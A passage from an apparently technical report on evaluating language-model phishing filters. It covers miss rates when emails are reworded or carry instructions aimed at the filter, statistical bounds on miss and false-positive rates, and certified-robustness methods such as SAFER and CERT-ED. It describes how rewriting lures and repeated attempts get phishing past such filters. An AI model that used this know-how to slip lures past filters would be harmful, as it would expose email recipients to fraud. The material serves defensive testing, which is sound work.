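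| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 emails, reworded once | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| The same 189, reworded, with six different instructions to the filter | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 original emails with one instruction to the filter | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

Adding instructions to the reworded emails made GPT-4o and Claude miss fewer of them. Honest senders rarely address a filter, so the instructions themselves were probably a clue. Grok went from no misses to a few. The last row is harder to interpret because the 1,000 emails were not limited to ones the models had caught before, so some of the misses may have been unrelated to the instruction.

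The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of 10–40% for its attacks, but the rates in its results range from 0% to 12.7%. The attack instructions came from a short list of templates, and nobody revised them after a failure, so the low rates are weak evidence of how often a sender who did revise them would succeed.

Hasan and colleagues tested the models on 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The models missed no more phishing than in English, although nine emails are too few to show much. They did flag more legitimate emails. Claude's FPR rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other languages, Grok's from 24.1% to 43.3%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%. An operator might respond by making the filter more lenient in those languages, which would give senders a reason to use them. Testers should therefore measure recall and the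 FPR separately for each language that the organisation receives.

### How long a result lasts

A test result for this kind of filter applies only to the combination of model, prompt and version tested. GPT-4o-mini's results differ greatly from prompt to prompt, and the repaired prompt's good result with one model did not carry over to another. The claim that "GPT-4o-mini detects phishing" is therefore incomplete without the prompt, as is the claim that "this prompt is robust" without the model.

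The report has to identify the exact version of the model. A provider may update a model it rents out over the internet without changing its name, so the report should give a dated version if there is one. It should also include the threshold, the settings and the software that turns the model's answer into a verdict. In most of PhishNChips, Llama 4 Scout failed to give a clear answer in about 20% of cases, and Litvak used other models to interpret its responses. A working filter has to either deliver or block those emails, and that choice will change its recall and FPR.

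If any of these parts changes, the old result applies only to the previous version of the filter. Senders also improve, so an expiry date is a sensible precaution even if the filter stays the same.

Retesting an updated filter has to include a new search for lures that beat it. Rerunning the lures that beat the old version catches weaknesses that survived the update, but those lures were optimised against a different filter. In AgentPhishing, GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 12 lures optimised against Kimi K2.5 but only 5 of the 11 optimised against GPT-5.4 itself.

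## Turning test results into a statistical bound

Two of the email agents in the AgentPhishing study caught every lure optimised against them, but each faced only 11 or 12, so the upper limit on their miss rates at 95% confidence is about 22–24%.

### The binomial bound

Suppose a tester draws n rewrites independently from one source, and the filter misses each with the same unknown probability p. The chance of k or fewer misses is then:

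**P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rewrites out of n. The higher the miss rate p, the smaller this chance. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. If the miss rate were any higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

If the filter misses nothing, only the first term remains, and the limit has a simple formula:

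**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Claiming with 95% confidence that a filter misses at most 1% of rewrites takes at least 299 independent rewrites without a miss. With 299, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.997%, and with 298 it is just over 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 for safety tests of chatbots, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of rewrites tested.

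A larger test can support the same claim despite some misses.

| Misses | Rewrites needed for "at most 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

The smallest test uses only 299 rewrites, but it is hard to pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the rate the claim allows, would miss at least one rewrite and fail 78% of the time. The same filter would have about a 77% chance of passing the test with 1,693 rewrites.

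The tester must fix the number of rewrites and the number of misses allowed before testing begins. If a vendor runs five separate tests of 299 rewrites and publishes only the best, a filter that misses 1% of rewrites has a 22% chance of a published result with no misses, compared with 5% for a single test.

Reports should also state whether the limit is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. A test with no misses then needs 368 rewrites to support "at most 1%".

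The textbook margin of error is unsuitable here because it shrinks to zero when there are no misses. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated several kinds of interval for measures such as recall. When recall was high and the sample was smaller than 50, the textbook 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. In every case, the Clopper–Pearson interval contained it at least 95% of the time.

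### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the miss rate for messages drawn from the tested source. In a rewriting test, the source is the pool of lures, the model that rewrites them, the model's instructions, and the check that removes harmless rewrites. Changing any of these gives a different source with its own miss rate.

The bound also depends on the mix of messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 10 of Heiding's 363 phishing emails, which gives an upper limit of about 4.6% on its miss rate if the emails are a random sample. All ten misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails, for which the limit is about 30%. The 4.6% limit applies only to a source in which about one in seven phishing emails is of the everyday kind.

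Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test source to future messages, a clean test puts no limit on the future failure rate. For example, a filter that misses every lure about school fees will probably pass if the test source almost never produces such lures. If next month's phishing consists almost entirely of them, the filter will miss almost all of it.

A partial link gives a partial bound. If a share w of future lures comes from the tested source and nothing is known about the rest, the worst possible miss rate is:

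**w × (tested limit) + (1 − w) × 100%**

If the tested limit is 1% and 90% of lures come from the tested source, the overall limit is 10.9%. Most of that comes from the untested 10% of lures, so adding more rewrites from the tested source would barely reduce it.

### Ten rewrites of one lure

A filter that misses one rewrite of a lure is more likely to miss the others, because they usually share a request, a link and often a pretext. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two rewrites of the same lure are no more likely to get the same verdict than rewrites of different lures, and 1 if all rewrites of a lure always get the same verdict. With m rewrites of each lure, the variance of the measured miss rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

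**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

For 1,000 lures with ten rewrites each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 rewrites give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Adding more rewrites of the same lures hardly helps, because each lure gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent tests, which is two here. A tester who only wants the average miss rate should use as many lures as possible, with one rewrite of each.

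Even a fairly low correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the study's 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula because the design effect is only an approximation for the variance. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation itself, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each lure has its own miss rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. The methods give quite different limits for a filter that misses none of the 10,000 rewrites.

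| Method | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Treat all 10,000 rewrites as independent | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.10% |
| Put 1,800 into the binomial formula | 0.16% |
| Count each lure as one test | 0.30% |

A clean test can't show which correlation is right, since all the verdicts are the same. Counting lures instead of rewrites avoids the problem. If the tester draws the lures independently and no rewrite gets through, 0.30% is an exact upper limit on the chance that at least one of ten rewrites of a new lure gets through. The average miss rate can't be higher than that. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people who disclose mental health problems, was similarly cautious. It used five rephrasings of each questionnaire item but averaged the results within 42 symptom groups before calculating any errors.

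When the test contains misses, the tester can estimate the correlation from the data. Anglin's simulations suggest also correcting for a small number of groups. With 20 writers of about 30 texts each, one adjusted 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time without this correction and 94.7% with it.

Reports have to make clear what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33–3.09% for the rate per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

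Rewrites can also be related through the model that wrote them. Suppose a filter passes against lures from six language models. Even if the six were a random sample of all the models attackers use, the filter could fail against up to 39% of those models. Testing thousands more lures from the same six would not lower that figure.

### When the attacker tries again

A bound on the miss rate describes a single attempt. If a sender makes N independent attempts, each with probability p of getting through, the chance of at least one success is:

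**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

For p = 1% and N = 100, a filter that catches 99% of rewrites has a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some lures are much easier to catch than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the beta-binomial model to account for these differences. Under this model, if the average miss rate is 1%, a sender who keeps rewriting one randomly chosen lure has the following chances of success.

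| Correlation between rewrites of one lure | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1% |

With a high correlation, the filter misses a few lures most of the time and the others almost never, so rewriting an unsuccessful lure rarely helps. This protects only against senders who stick with one lure. A sender who uses a new, independently chosen lure for each attempt still has a 63% chance of success. Correlation also makes the test less informative.

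Feng and colleagues tested their model on attempts to get chatbots to answer 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that one type of attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, which is another reason to report miss rates after different numbers of attempts.

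Real attempts depart from the model in other ways:

- **Feedback raises the chance of success.** A sender who learns from each verdict is no longer drawing from the tested source, so neither the 63% nor the lower figures are upper limits.
- **Random verdicts help persistent senders.** If a filter's answer varies from run to run, sending the same email again may be enough.
- **Blocking the sender lowers the chance.** A mail provider that closes an account after ten suspicious messages prevents the other ninety, unless the sender has more accounts.

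Testing a model once per request can miss many failures, because its answers can vary at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several chatbots. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers let it choose at random and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

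Testers can still calculate a bound for a sender who adapts, but they have to count whole campaigns. As Kaur points out, a hundred attempts that build on one another are a single trial. The tester would have to start a new search for each lure, using nothing from earlier searches. If 29 such campaigns all fail, the chance that a new campaign of the same kind succeeds is at most 10%, at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% would again take 299 campaigns. The bound applies only to the search method and number of attempts used in the test, and a better method could succeed more often.

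### Guarantees on the false-positive rate

The tester can use the same reasoning to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate. The tester scores a set of legitimate emails not used in training (the calibration mail) and sets the threshold near the top of those scores.

Conformal prediction derives a bound by ranking emails by their filter scores. Suppose there are 999 legitimate calibration emails and one new legitimate email. If the new email is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. Flagging only emails that score above the tenth-highest calibration score therefore gives a 1% chance of a false alarm, for any filter and any distribution of scores.

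That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. The set they actually drew may have produced a threshold that is too low, and in this example there is a 46% chance that the filter's true FPR is above 1%.

Neyman–Pearson classification gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of choosing such a threshold. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester would use the fifth-highest of the 999 scores instead of the tenth. This guarantee requires at least 299 calibration emails, because with fewer, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. The stricter threshold lowers recall.

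Both methods assume that the calibration mail and the future mail are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change the probability of any result. Hakim and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by setting thresholds on old public mail, and the FPR was over 20% instead of the intended maximum of 1%. Changes in an organisation's own mail can also break it, for instance when a new booking system starts sending automatic reminders.

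Weighted conformal prediction can repair some of these failures. It gives each calibration email a weight equal to how common such emails are in the future mail divided by how common they are in the calibration mail. Suppose the calibration mail consists of 800 personal and 200 automatic emails, and a threshold wrongly flags two of the personal ones and eight of the automatic ones. The FPR is 1%. If half the organisation's mail is automatic, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the estimated FPR is:

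**(2 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) / 1,000 ≈ 2.1%**

The tester can now see that the threshold has to be higher. Hakim and colleagues note that the weights can come from unlabelled mail, which is much easier to get. But unlabelled mail contains some phishing, which can distort the weights. Weighting also can't replace missing examples. If the calibration mail contains no appointment reminders, the tester can't use it to learn how the filter scores them, whatever the weights.

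A tester could apply the same methods to phishing scores to guarantee a maximum miss rate. A single threshold generally can't meet targets for both misses and false alarms, so the tester has to set it for one and measure the other on separate mail.

### Forecasting rare misses

A large mail provider may care about failures that are too rare to appear in any practical test. To support the claim that a filter misses at most one in 10,000 rewrites, a tester needs about 30,000 independent rewrites without a miss. Several research groups have tried to estimate how often similarly rare failures occur in chatbots, using much smaller tests.

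Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce a harmful answer, which is more informative than whether it produced one on a single try. The equivalent for a filter would be the share of rewrites it misses for each lure. They converted each probability p into a score:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

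Researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They are accurate enough to warn a developer that a serious failure is likely, but not to support a claim such as "at most 0.01%". The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt.

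Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure each prompt's risk, matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They sampled answers from an altered version of the chatbot that fails more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but they needed full access to the model.

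They also had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 45% chance with the riskiest rewrite. If filters are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, testing one rewrite per lure measures the average efficiently but gives little information about each lure.

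Nazeri and colleagues object that forecasts and estimates of this kind come without guarantees. Their own method searches for harmful answers to a single prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a proven lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer, because any answers the search missed can only add to it. In one experiment, the lower limit was about 0.00004%, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the same amount of computation was 5.2%. Only an upper limit can support a claim of robustness, because a lower limit shows just that the system fails at least that often.

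### Certificates that depend on sampling

Some robustness certificates for text also use the binomial bound. They apply to a smoothed classifier, which makes many randomly altered copies of a message and takes the majority verdict. Nobody can check every possible copy, so *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for the classifier's average score over the copies, then calculates how far an attacker could lower that score. For example, if a filter flags all of 1,000 random copies, we can be 95% confident that it would flag at least 99.7% of all possible copies.

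The randomness comes from the tester's copies, so the certificate applies even when the attacker chooses changes deliberately. Each certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 50 of 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average, so testers who certify many messages need a much higher confidence level for each.

### Wording the claim

A statistical claim about a filter should give the source of the messages, the sample size, the grouping, the confidence level, the number of attempts, the FPR and the date. With invented figures, it might read:

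On 1 December 2026, the laboratory tested version 4.2 of the filter with a threshold of 0.60. It drew 473 lures at random from the phishing that one hospital's staff had reported between January and June 2026. A language model rewrote each lure ten times without seeing the filter's verdicts. The appendix gives the model's dated version and instructions. Raters who did not know the verdicts confirmed that every rewrite still made the harmful request. For one of the 473 lures, at least one rewrite got through. With 95% confidence, at least one of ten such rewrites would get through for at most 1% of the lures in this source. The filter also flagged 8 of 2,000 legitimate emails drawn at random from the hospital's November mail. With 95% confidence, its false-positive rate on that month's mail was at most 0.8%. These results do not cover other rewriting models, senders who adapt to the filter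 or later versions of the filter.

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. A laboratory that wants 95% confidence that both hold can calculate each limit at 97.5%, which would raise both slightly.

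## Proving that a few changed words cannot alter the verdict

Unlike a statistical bound, a robustness certificate guarantees that no change within a defined set will get a particular message past the filter, even if the sender knows exactly how the filter works. Most certificates for text cover word changes, and a message's certified radius is the number of word changes covered.

Researchers mostly use two methods to prove this. Interval bound propagation follows the permitted changes through the filter's neural network to find the lowest score they could produce. Randomised smoothing, which needs no access to the network's internals, runs the filter on many randomly altered copies of the message and counts each verdict as a vote. The proof limits how far a sender's changes could shift the vote.

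### Carrying ranges through the network

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) introduced the first certificates against word swaps. The tester starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. The network reads each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the tester records the lowest and highest value of each number across the word and its substitutes. These ranges contain every permitted version of the email. The tester uses them to calculate the range of possible outputs for each unit in the network's first layer, then the second, and so on up to the final score. If the lower end of the final range is above the threshold for blocking an email, no permitted version can get through.

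As a toy example, suppose each word's embedding is a single number. "Renew" is 0.8, and its substitutes "extend" and "update" are 0.6 and 0.9. "Permit" is 0.5, and its substitute "pass" is 0.4. The network has two units and subtracts one unit's output from the other's.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| u (renew, extend or update) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| v (permit or pass) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| a = 2u − v | 0.7 | 1.4 |
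| b = u − v | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| score = a − b | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The calculated minimum score of 0.2 proves that the filter flags all six versions when the threshold is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the proof fails, although the filter still flags all six because the score a − b equals u, which never falls below 0.6. The calculated minimum is lower because it combines the lowest a, which requires "extend", with the highest b, which requires "update", and no email can contain both words in the same place. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that any version gets through.

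The calculation tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each unit, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Checking every version of an email separately would be infeasible, since a 100-word email with five substitutes for each word has more than 10⁷⁷ versions. The calculation also involves no sampling, so the result has no chance of error.

The main problem is that the ranges become wider than necessary at each layer. Jia and colleagues made them much tighter by training the network to keep its worst-case error low. This works for small networks, but in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) could not get a usable result for BERT, a 2018 language model that many text classifiers build on. They explain that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Many current filters use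 models with at least as many layers as BERT.

### Voting on copies with random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used smoothing to certify larger models against the same kind of change. The sender may replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. SAFER makes random copies of the text, replacing each word with one from a longer list of up to 100 related words, and takes the model's majority verdict on the copies.

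The proof depends on how much these lists overlap. Suppose the lists for "renew" and "extend" have 95 of their 100 words in common. Swapping one for the other can shift the vote by at most five percentage points, because 95% of the random replacements are equally likely for either word. With k such swaps, the overlap is 0.95ᵏ, so five swaps can shift the vote by at most 22.6 points and ten by at most 40.1. If the filter flags 90% of the original's copies, five swaps can't change the verdict, but ten might, because the share flagged could fall to 49.9%.

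At this rate, certifying a long text with every word swapped would be impossible. SAFER can do it because of how it builds its lists, which is by following chains of synonyms. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, they all get the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the random copies.

Longer lists allow more of these free swaps but also make the copies harder to classify. Ye and colleagues measured this on IMDB film reviews with a small network. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and the proof covers.

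| Maximum list length | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The two interval methods reached certified accuracies of 79.7% and 78.7% on the same IMDB reviews. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER reached 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the interval methods. With BERT, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.4%. Each certificate required 5,000 copies of the review and had at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

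Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the synonym table and the training. Zhao and colleagues report 76.5% on IMDB for their method and say it beat every method they compared it with, including SAFER.

In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) attacked SAFER with three tools that choose replacement words by their own methods. Its accuracy on IMDB fell from 91.8% to between 23.8% and 38.2%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only SAFER's own table of replacement words, but an attacker has no reason to stick to that table.

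TextFooler, one of the three tools, reduced SAFER's accuracy to 23.8%. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) also tested SAFER on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler and found an accuracy of 83.8%. The results probably differ mainly because they reused reviews that had fooled an undefended model, while Moon's team ran TextFooler against SAFER itself.

### Deleting words at random

A certificate that covers only word swaps no longer applies if the sender adds a single word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) allows the sender to add, remove and replace words in any combination. It makes copies of the email, deleting each word with probability p, independently of the others. A classifier trained on emails shortened in this way then classifies each copy.

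Suppose the classifier flags at least a share m of the copies, where m is a lower confidence bound from a sample, and the sender then replaces r words. The proof has four steps:

1. The chance that a copy has lost all r replaced words is pʳ.
2. Such a copy is identical to the copy of the original email with the same words deleted, so it gets the same verdict.
3. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can get a different verdict. In the worst case, the share of flagged copies falls to m − (1 − pʳ).
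4. The majority still flags the email if this is above 0.5, which means that pʳ must be greater than 1.5 − m.

The certified radius is therefore:

**r = the whole part of ln(1.5 − m) / ln p**

Huang and colleagues give a general formula for any number of classes, which reduces to this one when there are two. They also prove that replacing words is the sender's best option, so the same radius also holds for adding or removing words.

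With p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, the formula gives ln 0.51 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.4, so the certificate covers six word changes. A unanimous vote would raise the result only to 6.6, so the certificate would still cover six. At p = 0.95, the maximum is 13 word changes.

Removing words is much less dangerous than adding them. With the same p and m, the general bound covers 37 changes if the sender can only remove words, but still only six if the sender can only add them. Removed words can't influence the classifier, whereas at least one of six added words appears in 47% of the copies.

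Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on the SpamAssassin collection, whose emails average 228 words. An ordinary classifier without smoothing had an accuracy of 98.0%.

| Deletion probability | Average words left | Accuracy | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 | 97.8% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 11 | 97.8% | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 84.2% | 25 | 68 |

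At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the median email has the highest radius the formula allows, so a better classifier couldn't raise the median radius. At 99%, the limit is much higher, but the classifier is less accurate and its votes are less decisive. A radius of 25 at that rate corresponds to a vote of only about 72%.

The accuracies in the table come from a majority vote over 1,000 copies of each email, but even single copies are surprisingly informative. The median radius of 10 at a 95% deletion rate means at least 90% of the median email's copies, with about 11 words each, got the same verdict. SpamAssassin is probably unusually easy, because its spam and legitimate mail are old and differ in topic and source. Modern phishing that resembles office mail would probably produce closer votes and smaller radii.

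Short messages are also harder. On news items averaging 38 words, accuracy with 99% deletion was 25%, no better than guessing among the four topics. *AdaptDel* (2025) replaces the fixed deletion rate with one that adapts to the input, and still covers additions, removals and replacements.

### Certificates for reordering and for large language models

Text-CRS certifies classifiers separately against synonym swaps, word reordering, word insertion and word deletion. For each type of edit, it uses its own kind of random change and its own measure of the edit's size. With BERT, the best certified accuracy for each type ranged from 89.6% to 95.6% on news, product reviews and film reviews. Ordinary accuracy without smoothing was between 91.5% and 94.4%.

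These figures apparently count a text as certified however small its radius, so they are less impressive than they look. The radii can also be hard to translate into changes of wording. For insertions, the radius is a distance between embeddings. At a radius of 2, the BERT classifier could withstand about 53% of random insertions from among the five nearest words and only 11% from among the fifty nearest.

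Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS can't guarantee robustness to even one freely chosen insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words, because it also limits how far words may move in total. If a sender deletes the first word of a 100-word text, the other 99 words each move forward one place and the resulting blank moves 99 places to the end, for a total of 198 places. The highest limit Text-CRS can certify for that text is 100. A certificate could still cover deleting a word near the end.

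Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, partly because these make it hard to preserve the original meaning. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2023, because a sender can have a language model paraphrase an entire email and keep the request.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for large language models that the tester can access only by sending them text. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms and groups them by the similarity of their embeddings. It counts only the votes in the largest group, on the assumption that copies outside it have probably changed in meaning.

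With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 3.51 words for news items, 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for maths problems. Preparing the copies was about 6.8 times faster than with an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the missing words.

CluCERT's radius is closer to an estimate than a proven limit. The formula includes a factor for how often changed words alter the verdict, and the researchers approximate it by assuming that two events are independent. Setting the factor to its maximum of 1 would be safe and would barely reduce the radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. Two other problems look harder to fix. The radius measures changes to the shortened text, but a sender edits the full email, and that edit could change which words the model keeps. The main theorem also applies to votes over all the random copies, whereas CluCERT counts votes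 only in the largest group, which may be a different group after an edit.

| Method | Permitted changes | Texts tested | Copies per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | Film and product reviews | None |
| SAFER | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | Film and product reviews | 5,000 |
| Text-CRS | Swaps, reordering, insertions or deletions, within separate limits | News, film and product reviews | About 100,000 |
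| CERT-ED | Any additions, removals and replacements up to the radius | News, satire, film reviews and spam | 5,000 |
| CluCERT | Replacements in a shortened text | News, film reviews and maths problems | 1,000 |

The interval results in this table come from Ye's comparison. Only Huang and colleagues tested their certificate on spam, and none of these studies used a phishing dataset.

### Why a full rewrite is out of reach

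Suppose a language model rewords a 120-word lure so thoroughly that the two versions are 80 word changes apart. Even with a unanimous vote, CERT-ED could cover 80 changes only if p⁸⁰ were above 0.5, which requires p to be above 0.991. At that deletion rate, a copy has about one word left on average, and 35% of the copies are blank.

If the classifier lets blank copies through, at most 65% of the lure's copies can count as phishing, and the radius can't exceed 18. If it flags them, it still has to recognise the lure almost every time from one or two random words. Making more copies would not help, because it would only measure the vote more precisely.

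Even a better proof would face a more basic problem, because 80 word changes are enough to turn the parking email into a lunch invitation that shares only some common words with the original. A certificate with a radius of 80 would therefore guarantee that the filter also flags the lunch invitation.

The distance between phishing and legitimate emails limits every method that counts word changes. If a filter correctly flags a lure and correctly delivers a legitimate email d changes away, the certified radii of the two emails must add up to less than d. Otherwise, some text between them would have to get both verdicts. Two 120-word emails are at most 120 changes apart, and a real reminder from the facilities office might be only five changes from the lure. If the lure had a certified radius of five, the filter would also flag the real reminder.

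Synonym tables avoid this problem by restricting what each word can become instead of how many words can change, so SAFER can cover a change to every word. But its guarantee applies only if the new email has the same number of words in the same order, with every replacement taken from the table. It does not cover an email that merges two sentences or adds "please".

Attackers can add more words than these radii cover. Lowd and Meek got half of their blocked spam past early filters by adding 30 words. The largest median radius in the SpamAssassin experiment was 25 words, at a deletion rate that reduced accuracy to 84%.

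### Cost and gaps in the guarantee

CERT-ED took about 3.3 seconds per SpamAssassin email on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. RanMASK, an older method that hides words instead of deleting them and certifies only against word replacements, took 13.9 seconds. Certifying 100,000 emails a day with CERT-ED would require about four A100s running continuously.

Certification takes much more computation when the filter uses a large language model. Hakim and colleagues' Llama filter took 4.6 seconds per email. At that speed, 5,000 calls made one after another would take more than six hours for one email. Running them in parallel would save time but not computation. The model would probably also need special training to classify emails with most of their words missing.

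A tester can calculate certificates for a sample of lures in advance, so an operator doesn't have to certify incoming mail. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original, so the operator has to use the smoothed one in the real filter and run a vote on every email.

The proof covers a vote over every possible copy, but a working filter can only sample some of them. In the example with p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, six replaced words could reduce the true share of flagged copies to 52.1%. A filter that voted on 1,000 copies would then let the email through about 9% of the time, and the sender could send it again. Claiming a radius of five instead of six would largely solve this, because the share would be 58% in the worst case and a vote on 1,000 copies would almost never let the email through.

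The certificate can also be wrong, because m comes from a sample. Huang and colleagues used 95% confidence, but a higher level barely reduces the radius when the vote is decisive. If the classifier flags all 4,000 copies, the radius at p = 0.9 is six at both 95% and 99.999% confidence.

Changing a few words can reverse a message's meaning. Adding "never" before "log in" can turn a lure into a warning. CERT-ED's certificate covers this change like any other, so a filter certified to flag the lure must also flag the warning. If the tester splits the text at spaces, a link counts as one word, so replacing the link to a fake login page with a link to the company's real one is a single change. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of whether an email is still phishing. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise found it a poor guide to whether altered reviews kept their label.

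### Where these certificates are useful

Many of the changes senders make are small, such as misspelling words to avoid detection, swapping a few synonyms, or changing the name and amount in a template. A misspelling counts as one word change however many letters it affects, so a radius of six covers any misspelling of any six words. For the median SpamAssassin email, a certificate with that radius covers at least 10³⁸ different texts, which are too many to test one by one, and the certificate makes doing so unnecessary.

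Testers can also use certificates to decide where to look for weaknesses. A lure with a radius of zero is a sensible place to start an adaptive search, although it isn't necessarily fragile, since the proof may just be too weak.

Smoothing may also help against attacks that go beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran several automatic attacks on 1,000 SpamAssassin emails. TextFooler, which swaps words, reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 36.2%, but CERT-ED's only from 97.2% to 95.5%. BERT-Attack, another word-swapping tool, reduced accuracy to 54.6% and 94.7% respectively. They stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, which favours the slower smoothed classifier. These tools change individual words, so the results are weak evidence about emails that a language model has rewritten.

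A tester who reports certificates should give the share of lures certified at each radius, along with the false positive rate. Otherwise, a vendor could increase the radius just by flagging more mail. For example, if the filter flags an email when more than 30% of its copies look like phishing, rather than more than 50%, the radius at p = 0.9 and m = 0.99 rises from six to eleven, but the filter also flags more legitimate mail. The SpamAssassin medians combine spam and legitimate mail, so they don't show how many word changes the verdicts on spam could withstand.

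## Proving robustness over a region of meaning

A certificate based on the number of changed words can't cover a full rewrite, because two versions of the same lure may share hardly any wording. Their embeddings can still be close together. If a filter classifies embeddings, a tester can define a region around the embeddings of a lure and its rewrites, then try to prove that the filter flags every point in it. The proof would cover any rewrite whose embedding falls in the region, however many words it changes.

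Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, developed this method for classifiers that screen questions to chatbots. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to refuse. Like a phishing filter, each must catch one kind of message, whatever its wording.

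### From rewrites to a proved box

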